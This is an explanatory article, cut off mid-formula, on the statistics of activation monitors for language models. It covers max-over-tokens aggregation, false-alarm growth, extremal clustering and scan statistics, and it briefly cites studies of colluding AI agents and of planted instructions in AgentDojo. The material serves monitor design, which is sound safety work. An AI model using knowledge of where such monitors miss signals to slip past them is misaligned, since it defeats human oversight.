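# Controlling false alarms in activation monitors that take the maximum over tokens and concepts

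## How an activation monitor turns many scores into one alarm

An activation monitor is a safety device for large language models such as Gemini. It reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing text, and raises an alarm when they resemble a pattern its designers associate with something unwanted, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind has put such monitors into user-facing versions of Gemini (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

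An activation monitor usually scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, often for several unwanted concepts at once. In many designs, one high score is enough to raise an alarm. Whether harmless text sets off the alarm then depends on the highest of many scores, which is distributed differently from a typical score.

### From text to scores

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so an activation reflects the token's context as well as the token itself. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each of its activations holds 8,192 numbers. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read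 the model's activations at layer 31, which they chose by cross-validation with an early version of their probe.

A probe is a small classifier that turns an activation into a score for one concept. The simplest kind is linear:

$$s_t = w \cdot a_t + b$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $w$ is a vector of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant. Developers usually learn $w$ from labelled examples. A cruder method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Either way, $w$ defines a direction in activation space, called the concept direction, and the score measures how far an activation points along it. Many designs then apply a sigmoid function, which maps the scores to between 0 and 1 without changing their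 order.

Scoring activations adds very little computation, because the model has to compute them anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their simplest probe uses about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for a separate 8-billion-parameter model reading the same token. A designer can therefore score every token and add another concept whenever one seems worth watching.

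### From many scores to one number

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, a monitoring system built on many small concepts, give "You will regret this unless you pay me" as a sample threat. Count each word as one token, and suppose that a probe for threats produces these scores (invented here for the arithmetic):

| You | will | regret | this | unless | you | pay | me |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
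| 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The monitor uses a formula called the aggregation rule to combine the scores into one number for the whole message. Common rules produce very different numbers from the same eight scores.

| Aggregation rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | 1.00 |
| Last token | $s_n$ | 0.00 |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 8.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window of 3 | $\max_t \frac{1}{3}(s_t + s_{t+1} + s_{t+2})$ | 3.33 |
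| Maximum of an exponential moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\max_t m_t$, with $m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)m_{t-1}$ and $m_0 = 0$ | 4.25 |
| Softmax weighting, temperature $\phi = 5$ | $\sum_t e^{s_t/\phi} s_t \, / \, \sum_t e^{s_t/\phi}$ | 3.36 |
| Attention weighting, $q_t = 2$ at "regret" and 0 elsewhere | $\sum_t e^{q_t} s_t \, / \, \sum_t e^{q_t}$ | 4.11 |
| MultiMax, two heads, the second peaking at 3 | $\sum_h \max_t s_{h,t}$ | 11.00 |

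These results lie on different scales, so a 3.33 under one rule can't be compared directly with an 8 under another, and each rule needs its own threshold. A result is evidence of harm only to the extent that it stands out from the results for harmless inputs under the same rule. If the threat comes at the end of a harmless 792-token document whose scores average zero, the maximum is still 8, provided no harmless token scores higher, but the mean drops from 1 to 0.01. Random variation in the mean also shrinks, but more slowly. If harmless scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of $n$ of them has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the score of 8 raises the mean by $8/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. That is 2.8 standard deviations for the message alone and 0.28 for the long document, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

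This dilution is the main reason designers turn to maxima. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues blamed it for the weakness of mean probes on long inputs and introduced an exponential moving average to fix it. At each token, the running average moves halfway towards the new score, and the monitor keeps the highest average. They apply the sigmoid before averaging, which caps what any one token can contribute. Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax out of the same concern that a long prompt could dilute a harmful request. Their probe passes each activation through a small neural network and scores the result with several weight vectors, or heads. Each head contributes its highest score from anywhere in the text.

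The other rules either fall between a mean and a maximum or use neither. Reading only the last token works if the model has carried the relevant information forward to it. Softmax weighting gives high scores more influence, and the temperature $\phi$ sets how much more. At $\phi = 1$ the eight scores yield 7.98, almost the maximum, while a very large $\phi$ gives nearly the plain mean. Attention weighting learns a second vector, and the products of that vector with the activations, the $q_t$ in the table, determine how much each token counts. This method depends on the vector giving the most weight to the right tokens. If it favoured "me" over "regret", the result would be 0.56.

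A monitor can also take the maximum over rolling means or moving averages of the scores, so that an alarm requires a run of high scores. Anthropic's later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), averages over 16 tokens while the probe is being trained, so that one token with a spuriously high activation doesn't cause the whole exchange to be flagged. In operation, the system uses an exponential moving average instead, because it has to store only one number between tokens.

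Below, "maximum" always means the maximum of scores. Some methods instead pool the activations before applying the probe. The order makes no difference with mean pooling and a linear probe, but it does with max pooling. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes max pooling as taking the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens, and the resulting vector may not match the activation vector of any single token in the text.

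A second reason to take the maximum is that, even in short inputs, only some of the tokens that show a concept score high for it. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of tokens that belong to a concept with those of tokens from inputs without the concept, which formed a roughly normal curve around zero. In a dataset of images, which the model also cuts into tokens, only about 40% of the tokens showing a concept scored above the 98th percentile of that curve, even at the best layer. Yet most images with the concept had at least one token above that percentile, so a detector that uses only extreme tokens misses few of them. But by definition, 2% of the tokens in images without the concept also score above it, which is an average of two in an image of 100 tokens, so a usable threshold on the maximum has to be a good deal higher.

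A maximum keeps the highest score even when the spike is harmless. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples of benign texts that probes misclassify because they contain alarming technical vocabulary. Other concepts can't be identified from any single token. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes conversations, and they saw good reason to take every token into account because the stakes often depend on the whole exchange.

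A monitor also takes a maximum, in effect, if it raises an alarm at the first score that crosses a fixed limit. Some score crosses the limit exactly when the most extreme score does, so this rule flags the same texts as checking only the most extreme score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a streaming monitor, which scores the reply as the model writes it and can block everything after the first flag. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) likewise stops at the first step whose safety signal falls below a fixed limit.

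### The second maximum, over concepts

Most operators worry about more than threats. Give the same message to probes for two more of the concepts in *GAVEL*, again with invented scores:

| Concept | You | will | regret | this | unless | you | pay | me |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a threat | 0 | 1 | **8** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Payment | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Posing as a human | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

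If the monitor alarms whenever any concept reaches the threshold at any token, its score for the message is the largest cell in the table:

$$M = \max_c \max_t s_{c,t}$$

With the threshold at 6, one of the 24 cells triggers the alarm. If the threshold is lowered to 4, "pay" triggers it too, and would also do so in an ordinary invoice. Each comparison of a cell with the threshold is one look, and every look adds a chance of a false alarm.

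Tables of this shape appear under various names. *ActivationReasoning* (2025) collects the scores in an "activation matrix" and gives each concept its own threshold. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a study of AI agents that might conspire, the rows are agents and the columns are rounds of messages. To put the scores on a common scale, the study subtracts the average score of normal messages and divides by their standard deviation, so a score of 3 means three standard deviations above normal. According to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the maximum over tokens to search the model's training transcripts. The concepts were features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separately scored components. For each transcript, the pipeline computed the features' maximum activations and flagged those in the 99th percentile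 of a calibration set.

Rozenfeld and colleagues use logical rules to combine concepts. A concept counts as present if any token in a window shows it, and the window usually spans the whole conversation. Their rule for phishing, for example, requires that the model is creating content *and* that the content tells someone to click a link, grant access or hand over personal information. An "or" in a rule behaves like the maximum in the formula above, while an "and" is stricter because one stray cell can't trigger it alone.

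### Threshold, action and error rates

The last step compares the aggregated score with a threshold $\tau$. If the score exceeds $\tau$, the system stops the reply, substitutes a prepared answer, calls a human reviewer or passes the case to a monitor that uses more compute. This last option, called a cascade, tolerates more false alarms at the first stage, because a false alarm there leads to extra computation rather than a refused request.

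A threshold has a true positive rate, the share of harmful cases that set off the alarm, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless cases that do. To control the FPR, a designer needs to know the null distribution, which is the distribution of the score over harmless cases, and especially its upper quantiles. For example, 99% of harmless scores are at or below the 99% quantile, so a threshold there gives an FPR of at most 1%.

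Papers more often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the FPR as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The formula doesn't include a threshold, so Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, warns against reading AUROC as a measure of alarms. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.91, yet at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a variant that spaces the FPR logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%, which gives strict thresholds more weight.

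An FPR also means little unless the reader knows whether it counts tokens, inputs, conversations or tasks. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, completes 100 harmless tasks. Each task has two conversations, each conversation has five inputs, and each input has 200 tokens. The scores cross the threshold at 40 tokens, but high scores tend to cluster, so those tokens fall in only 20 inputs.

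| Alarm unit | Harmless units | Units with an alarm | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 200,000 | 40 | 0.02% |
| Input | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Conversation | 200 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Task | 100 | 12 | 12% |

All four rates describe the same monitor on the same day. The right one to use depends on what an alarm disrupts. Gao argues that for agents this is usually the task, since one alarm may halt it or send it to a reviewer, no matter how many harmless steps came before. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studies models that get stuck repeating themselves, measures the share of healthy responses that raise any alarm.

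Whatever the unit, a harmless one sets off the alarm when its highest score exceeds the threshold. Gao writes the false-alarm rate of a unit accordingly, as the probability that the maximum $Z$ over its harmless alarm opportunities passes $\tau$:

$$R_0(\tau) = \Pr(Z > \tau)$$

So the threshold has to come from the null distribution of the maximum, because a quantile of single-token scores will be too low. The table of scores for the message about payment had 24 cells. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and scoring three concepts on a prompt of that length gives a table of more than 2.7 million cells. How much higher must the threshold be for the larger table to let the same share of harmless inputs pass without an alarm?

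## Why false alarms rise with the number of tokens and concepts

Suppose that every look at a harmless input has the same probability $p$ of crossing the threshold, and that the looks are independent. One look stays below the threshold with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ looks stay below it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A single crossing is enough for an alarm, which makes the false positive rate (FPR) for the input

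$$R_0 = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 5% and $n$ = 10, all ten looks stay below the threshold 59.9% of the time, so the FPR is 40.1%. Gao uses the same example and also gives an FPR of 22.6% for five looks and 64.2% for twenty.

If the looks depend on one another in some unknown way, the per-look rate fixes only a range:

$$p \le R_0 \le \min(1,\, np)$$

The lower bound holds because the input raises an alarm whenever its first look crosses the threshold. The upper bound holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. Ten looks reach the lower bound of 5% if they always cross together, as they would if the monitor scored one token ten times. They reach the upper bound of 50% if no two ever cross on the same input, so independence isn't the worst case.

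At the low rates operators want, however, assuming independence gives nearly the worst-case FPR. With a per-look rate of 0.001% and 1,000 looks, independence gives an FPR of 0.995%, and the upper bound is 1%. Dependence between looks can therefore make the true rate much lower than the formula predicts, but only slightly higher.

Under the formula, the FPR also rises if an operator keeps the same threshold while inputs get longer. If a threshold gives an FPR of 1% on inputs of 1,000 tokens, and every further 1,000 tokens counts as another independent chance of an alarm, the FPR is 9.6% at 10,000 tokens, 63% at 100,000 and 99.996% at a million. Kramár and colleagues found that their attention probe overtriggered on long contexts, which was one reason they turned to MultiMax.

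A threshold for a maximum can produce too many false alarms on inputs longer than those used to set it, while a threshold for an average can do so on shorter ones. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) examines detectors of AI-generated text that average a score over all tokens. For one of them, Binoculars, the mean score of human texts is the same at every length, but scores vary more among short texts because each one averages fewer tokens. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts, Binoculars flagged 29.4% of those that were 10 tokens long.

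### How far the threshold has to rise

To hold the FPR for the input at $R_0$, the per-look rate has to fall to

$$p = 1-(1-R_0)^{1/n} \approx \frac{R_0}{n}$$

For a target of 1%, $p$ must be about 0.01 divided by the number of looks. The threshold that gives such a small $p$ depends on the upper tail of the null distribution. If the scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the threshold is 3.34 standard deviations for the 24-cell table for the message about payment. It is 5.78 standard deviations for a table of 2.7 million cells, which covers three concepts and 900,000 tokens. The larger table has more than 100,000 times as many cells, but its threshold is only 2.4 standard deviations higher.

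The threshold has to rise faster with the number of scores when the null distribution has a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The next table gives the threshold for an FPR of 1% under three null distributions: a standard normal, an exponential distribution in which a score exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, and a power law in which that probability is $x^{-4}$.

| Independent looks | Example | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
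|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one token, one concept | 2.33 | 4.61 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 tokens, one concept | 4.26 | 11.5 | 17.8 |
| 1,000,000 | a million tokens, one concept | 5.61 | 18.4 | 99.9 |
| 100,000,000 | a million tokens, 100 concepts | 6.36 | 23.0 | 316 |

The three scales aren't comparable, so only the growth within each column matters. With exponential tails, every thousandfold increase in looks adds 6.9 to the threshold. With the power law, it multiplies the threshold by 5.6, the fourth root of 1,000. With normal scores, each increase is smaller than the last, and watching 100 concepts instead of one over a million tokens raises the threshold by only 0.75 standard deviations. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) show in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* that the typical maximum of $n$ independent scores grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for a normal distribution,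 like $\ln n$ for an exponential one, and like $n^{1/\alpha}$ if the tail falls off as $x^{-\alpha}$.

The maximum of $n$ normal scores varies less as $n$ grows, so a threshold on long inputs is sensitive to small errors. With a million independent scores per input, half of all harmless inputs have a maximum above 4.83, and 1% have one above 5.61. Setting the threshold 0.8 standard deviations too low therefore raises the FPR from 1% to 50%.

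A histogram of ordinary scores can't show what type of tail the distribution has, because a curve can look normal in the middle and still have a much heavier tail than a normal curve. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, the scores of tokens without the concept formed a roughly normal curve, but a threshold that will be checked a million times depends on scores that occur about once in 100 million tokens. Extreme-value models instead fit the tail itself.

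Applying a sigmoid to the scores doesn't reduce false alarms either. It preserves the order of the scores, so the same inputs cross the transformed threshold. The thresholds of 4.26, 5.61 and 6.36 become 0.986, 0.996 and 0.998. A monitor that stores scores to two decimal places would round the last two to 1.00.

### Neighbouring tokens tend to cross together

Scores in real text are not independent, because the model computes each activation partly from the tokens before it. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) measured how much activations share with their context by projecting each one onto the space spanned by the preceding activations. In two language models run on samples from the Pile, a large collection of text, a context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. This result covers whole activations, but a probe reads a single direction. Its false alarms come from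 rare high scores, which may cluster more or less than its ordinary ones.

The standard measure of such clustering is the extremal index, $\theta$, which Leadbetter developed in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences* in 1983. The definition assumes a stationary sequence, meaning one that behaves alike, statistically, at every position, and it usually also requires that stretches far apart be nearly independent. Let the sequence grow longer and raise the threshold along with it, so that the expected number of crossings, $np$, approaches a fixed value $\tau$. Independent scores would all stay below the threshold with a probability that approaches $e^{-\tau}$. For dependent scores the limit is $e^{-\theta\tau}$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. For a long input and a high threshold, therefore,

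$$R_0 \approx 1-(1-p)^{\theta n}$$

The product $\theta n$ is the effective number of looks, the number of independent looks that would give the same FPR.

The extremal index is also the inverse of the mean cluster size. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) shows why by cutting the sequence into blocks of $r$ tokens. The expected number of crossings in a block is $rp$, which equals the probability that the block has any crossing multiplied by the mean number of crossings in blocks with at least one. If that mean is 2, half as many blocks contain a crossing as would if every crossing were in its own block, so $\theta$ is 0.5.

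The agent with 100 harmless tasks, from the table of alarm units above, fits this case. Its scores crossed the threshold at 40 of 200,000 tokens, and those tokens fell in 20 of the 1,000 inputs. Independence would predict an alarm on 3.9% of inputs, but the rate was 2%. Solving the formula for the effective number of looks gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1-R_0)}{\ln(1-p)} = \frac{\ln 0.98}{\ln 0.9998} \approx 101$$

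Each input had 200 tokens, so about half the looks were redundant.

For simple sequences, the extremal index $\theta$ follows from how the scores arise. If each score is the largest of three consecutive independent values, one high value produces a run of three high scores, so $\theta$ is 1/3. In an example that Leadbetter credits to L. de Haan, heavy-tailed shocks are multiplied by a factor $\rho$ at each step, and each score is the largest of all the faded past shocks. Here $\theta$ is $1-\rho$. If a shock keeps 90% of its strength from one token to the next, crossings come in clusters of ten on average.

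$\theta$ depends on the tail of the score distribution as well as on correlation. Buriticá and colleagues compare two versions of a sequence in which each score is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus independent noise. If the noise follows Student's $t$ distribution with $\alpha$ degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail, the absolute scores have extremal index $1-|\varphi|^{\alpha}$. With $\varphi$ = 0.9 and $\alpha$ = 4, that is 0.34, or about three crossings per cluster. If the noise is normal, the extremal index is 1, however close $\varphi$ is to 1. In the heavy-tailed sequence, one very large noise term pushes several consecutive scores over the threshold. With normal noise, a score that crosses a very high threshold usually exceeds it only slightly and falls back below it at the next step.

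For normal scores, the extremal index approaches its limit of 1 slowly as the threshold rises. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, the token after a crossing has about a 30% chance of crossing too at a threshold of 4.26, and still 13% at 6.36. An extremal index measured at a low threshold therefore overstates the clustering at a higher one, and an operator who relied on it would set the threshold too low.

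Majumdar and colleagues give a rougher rule for scores whose correlation dies out over some length $\xi$. They cut the sequence into $n/\xi$ blocks and treat the blocks as independent, which gives an effective number of $n/\xi$. But this counts block maxima, and a block's maximum crosses a threshold more often than a single score does. The equivalent number of independent single-token scores can lie anywhere from $n/\xi$ to nearly $n$. For a million tokens with a correlation length of 500, that is between 2,000 and a million, which puts the threshold for normal scores between 4.42 and 5.61.

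With light tails, even strong clustering lowers the threshold only modestly. If $\theta$ is 0.1, a million normally distributed scores need a threshold of 5.20 instead of 5.61 for an FPR of 1%. An operator who ignores the clustering and keeps 5.61 gets an FPR of 0.1% and misses some harmful inputs as a result. The opposite mistake, assuming a $\theta$ of 0.1 when the scores don't cluster, raises the FPR to almost 10%.

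The assumption of stationarity is also doubtful for text. Lubana and colleagues found that the correlation between activations depends on their position in the text, and that activations spread over steadily more dimensions as position increases. A per-token rate that holds for the first 1,000 tokens may therefore not hold for the last 1,000. If the rate varies but tokens are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$, which is easy to compute once the rates are known. Clustering is harder to summarise. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) points to the difficulty of defining an extremal index for general non-stationary sequences. Even among stationary sequences, Leadbetter cites one that has no extremal index, and *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) mentions a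 counterexample in which the inverse of the index is not the mean cluster size.

### Correlated concepts

Concepts overlap too. A probe for threats and a probe for blackmail will often respond to the same token. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of harmless activations, linear probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ have scores with correlation

$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

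If the activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two probes' scores would be the cosine of the angle between their concept directions. Two probes with the same direction count as one independent test, and two uncorrelated probes count as two if their scores are jointly normal. For correlations in between, the count depends on the threshold. Two normal scores with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.7 tests at a threshold of 4.26 and 1.9 at 6.36, because a smaller share of crossings involve both scores as the threshold rises.

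Geneticists have worked on this problem for longer. A genome-wide scan tests hundreds of thousands of markers, which are places where people's DNA differs, for a link to a disease. Nearby markers are correlated, as related concepts are. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) used 359,491 markers from about 3,000 people in Britain. They labelled a random half of the people "cases" and the rest "controls", recorded the strongest association, and repeated this 10,000 times. Since the labels were random, every association was a false alarm, and the strongest one in each run was a draw from the null distribution of the maximum. The threshold that 5% of runs exceeded was the same as it would be for 227,838 independent tests.

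This procedure is slow, so Dudbridge and Gusnanto also tried a shortcut that estimates the effective number from the correlations between markers, which gave 33,279. A threshold based on that figure and intended to limit the chance of any false alarm to 5% would allow a chance of nearly 30%. They didn't find this entirely surprising, because the shortcut came from research on population structure and the effective number depends on the threshold and the type of analysis.

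Most such shortcuts start from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix, which show how the total variation of $k$ tests divides among $k$ uncorrelated combinations of them. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* gives two formulas. One, by Cheverud and Nyholt, uses the variance of the eigenvalues:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = 1+(k-1)\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}(\lambda)}{k}\right)$$

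The other, by Li and Ji, counts 1 for every eigenvalue of at least 1 and then adds the fractional part of every eigenvalue. Both formulas give $k$ for uncorrelated tests and 1 for identical ones, but they can differ widely in between. For example, 100 concepts made up of ten unrelated groups of ten duplicates amount to ten distinct looks. Ten of the eigenvalues are 10 and the other 90 are zero, so Li and Ji's formula gives 10, while Cheverud and Nyholt's gives 91. For the two concepts with a correlation of 0.9, which are worth 1.7 to 1.9 looks, Li and Ji's formula gives 2 and Cheverud and Nyholt's gives 1.2.

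Results in genetics are also mixed. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that Li and Ji's method agreed well with simulations. Dudbridge and Gusnanto found that a single effective number of independent tests described the whole distribution of their strongest associations quite closely, though none of the shortcuts they tried could predict that number. But *A genome-wide scan statistic framework for whole-genome sequence data analysis* warns that theory doesn't guarantee such a number exists, and that relying on one can inflate the false positive rate. *Estimation of a significance threshold for epigenome‐wide association studies* reports a dataset where the distribution expected from independent tests fit poorly, with errors in opposite directions at low and high values. For a monitor, an effective number is safest as a description of maxima already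 measured on benign inputs, near the threshold in question.

### From a list of concepts to every direction

A monitor could also search a continuous range of directions, which makes the number of looks infinite. Particle physicists face the same problem, which they call the look-elsewhere effect, when they search for a new particle of unknown mass. They divide the probability of a false signal anywhere in the mass range by the probability at one fixed mass to get a trial factor. At low rates, the trial factor nearly equals the effective number of looks. When the ATLAS experiment discovered the Higgs boson, the probability of such a strong fluctuation was $1.7\times10^{-9}$ at one mass and $1.7\times10^{-7}$ anywhere between 110 and 600 GeV, according to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026). The trial factor was therefore about 100, even though the range contains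 infinitely many masses.

The trial factor is finite because neighbouring masses give nearly the same result. In *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, Gross and Vitells (2010) estimate it from how often the test statistic rises through a low level as the mass varies. They counted an average of 4.34 crossings per experiment in 100 simulations without a signal, extrapolated to high levels with a formula, and found excellent agreement with about a million further simulations. The mass range behaved like 5.58 independent regions. The trial factor was larger than 5.58 and grew in proportion to the strength of the fluctuation, because a search can also choose the mass within each region that best fits the noise. Their approximation gives a trial factor of about 22 at three standard deviations and 36 at five.

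Concept directions in a plane behave the same way. Suppose that harmless activations have two independent standard normal coordinates, and that the monitor takes the highest score over all directions in the plane. It then raises false alarms about as often as 8 independent single-direction tests would at a threshold of 3, and about as often as 13 would at a threshold of 5.

In any number of dimensions, the highest score over all unit directions has a simple form. If $\mu$ is the average harmless activation, then

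$$\max_{\|w\|=1} w\cdot(a-\mu) = \|a-\mu\|$$

The maximum occurs when $w$ points directly from the average $\mu$ towards the activation. A monitor that searched every direction would therefore measure only the activation's distance from the average and would not show which concept caused it.

The noise in that distance is large. If an activation has 8,192 coordinates, as in Llama-3.3-70B, and they are independent and standard normal, its typical length is about 90.5, and an FPR of 1% on a single token requires a threshold of about 92.2. The maximum of independent standard normal scores would need a threshold that high only if there were more than $10^{1800}$ of them. If a harmful concept shifts the activation by 8 standard deviations along one direction, a probe for that direction would catch it easily, even when the monitor takes the maximum over 100 million such scores. But the squared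 length rises on average by only 64, from 8,192 to 8,256, while its random variation has a standard deviation of 128, so length barely distinguishes the harmful token from any other. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their length mostly reflects the directions with the greatest variance, whether or not those have anything to do with harm.

A list of 100 named concepts is far from this limit and, under the same assumptions, requires a threshold of at most 3.72 for one token. The loss in sensitivity comes from searching directions where nobody has reason to expect harm.

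### Differences between inputs

Some harmless texts are more prone to false alarms from beginning to end, which creates dependence beyond local clustering. A chemistry lecture may contain hundreds of tokens that a probe for chemical weapons scores high, while a cookery blog may contain none. A crossing at one token therefore makes a crossing at another token in the same text more likely, however far apart they are. This breaks the assumption that distant stretches are nearly independent.

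Suppose that 99% of harmless inputs have a per-token rate of $10^{-7}$ and the remaining 1% have a rate of $10^{-3}$, with independent tokens within each input. The FPR is a weighted average over the two groups:

$$R_0 = 0.99\left[1-(1-10^{-7})^n\right] + 0.01\left[1-(1-10^{-3})^n\right]$$

The average per-token rate is about $10^{-5}$. Applying the formula for independent looks to that average gives a very different result for long inputs.

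| Tokens per input | True FPR | FPR predicted from the average rate | Effective number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.64% | 1.0% | 640 |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 9.6% | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 64% | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | nearly 100% | 11,000 |

By 10,000 tokens, almost every input in the risky group has set off an alarm. Further threshold crossings in that group raise the count of tokens over the threshold without adding alarms, and the other 99% of inputs cross it so rarely that they add alarms slowly. A prediction from the average rate is always too high when inputs have different rates, because $1-(1-p)^n$ rises more and more slowly as $p$ increases.

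No single extremal index fits the table. The ratio of effective looks to tokens is 0.64 at 1,000 tokens and 0.011 at a million. An operator who measured it on short inputs would predict far too many alarms on long ones. The reverse extrapolation is dangerous because it underestimates the FPR. A ratio measured at a million tokens would suggest that a 1,000-token input has 11 effective looks and an FPR of about 0.01%, when the true rate is 0.64%.

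An operator can make the same error if the sample misses the rare group. A random sample of 100 harmless inputs has a 37% chance of containing no risky ones. At 1,000 tokens, the operator would infer an FPR of about 0.01% from the low-risk inputs, when the true FPR is 64 times higher.

Which inputs raise the false alarms also depends on length. The risky 1% of inputs produce more than 98% of the false alarms at 1,000 tokens, but fewer than 10% at a million tokens. Gao found a similar concentration in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. At a threshold meant for an FPR of 5%, a monitor that used only the visible text raised false alarms on 2.67% of the harmless cases overall, but on 14.29% of those in the suite of tasks built around the workplace chat service Slack. The monitor raised only two false alarms, both in the Slack suite, which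 is too few to estimate that suite's rate precisely.

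## Scan statistics for searches over windows and subsets

A threshold high enough to keep the false positive rate (FPR) low over a million single-token scores will miss a long passage in which every token scores only slightly too high. Averaging over neighbouring tokens makes such a passage stand out. Because the passage could begin anywhere, the monitor has to try every position, and the highest average is called a scan statistic. *Efficient Regression Models for Scan Statistics* (2026) traces the method to papers by Joseph Naus in 1965. The method slides a window of fixed length along the data, records the most extreme result and compares it with what a null model would produce.

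For token scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a window of $w$ tokens, the scan statistic is

$$M_w = \max_i\,(s_i + s_{i+1} + \dots + s_{i+w-1})$$

Dividing by $w$ turns each sum into a mean without changing which window is highest, so the maximum of rolling means is a scan statistic too. In *Tail probabilities for the null distribution of scanning statistics*, Siegmund and Yakir (2000) define the term more broadly, as a maximum over any collection of subsets of the data. Their main example is a search for rectangles in a grid. A monitor that reads several layers could search for blocks of tokens and layers in the same way.

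### What averaging gains

Suppose harmless scores are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum over $w$ tokens then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w}$, and dividing the sum by $\sqrt{w}$ gives the window's z-score. If a harmful passage raises the scores of 50 consecutive tokens by 1 each, their sum rises by 50, and the z-score of the window that covers exactly those tokens averages $50/\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$.

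A monitor that checks tokens one at a time would rarely detect this passage. For an input of 1,000 tokens, an FPR of 1% requires a single-token threshold of 4.26. Each shifted token has a 0.06% chance of crossing it, and the chance that at least one of the 50 does is under 3%. A scan with 50-token windows needs a threshold of 3.88, by an approximation explained below. It detects the passage more than 99.9% of the time.

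Much of this gain depends on matching the window to the passage. The table gives the average z-score of the window that covers the most signal, for the 50-token passage and for a single token with a score of 8, like "regret" in the sample threat.

| Window length | Threshold for an FPR of 1% on 1,000 tokens | 50 tokens raised by 1 | One token at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
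| 50 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

A 10-token window's score falls below its threshold on average, but several such windows fit within the passage, and any of them could exceed it. A 200-token window has about an even chance of exceeding its threshold, because its 150 harmless tokens add noise. Windows of 10 or more tokens usually miss the single spike, whether it comes from a harmless technical term or a real threat.

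### Overlapping windows

Two 50-token windows that start one token apart share 49 tokens. For independent scores, the correlation between windows of $w$ tokens that start $k$ tokens apart is $1-k/w$ until it reaches zero, as Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2019) note in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables*. Neighbouring windows therefore have a correlation of 0.98, and windows that start at least 50 tokens apart are independent. An input of 1,000 tokens has 951 windows, and at most 20 of them can be chosen without overlap. The effective number of looks is between 20 and 951.

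Fang and Siegmund (2014), in *Poisson Approximation for Two Scan Statistics with Rates of Convergence*, give a formula for the FPR. For standard normal scores and a threshold of $z$ on the window's z-score, it becomes

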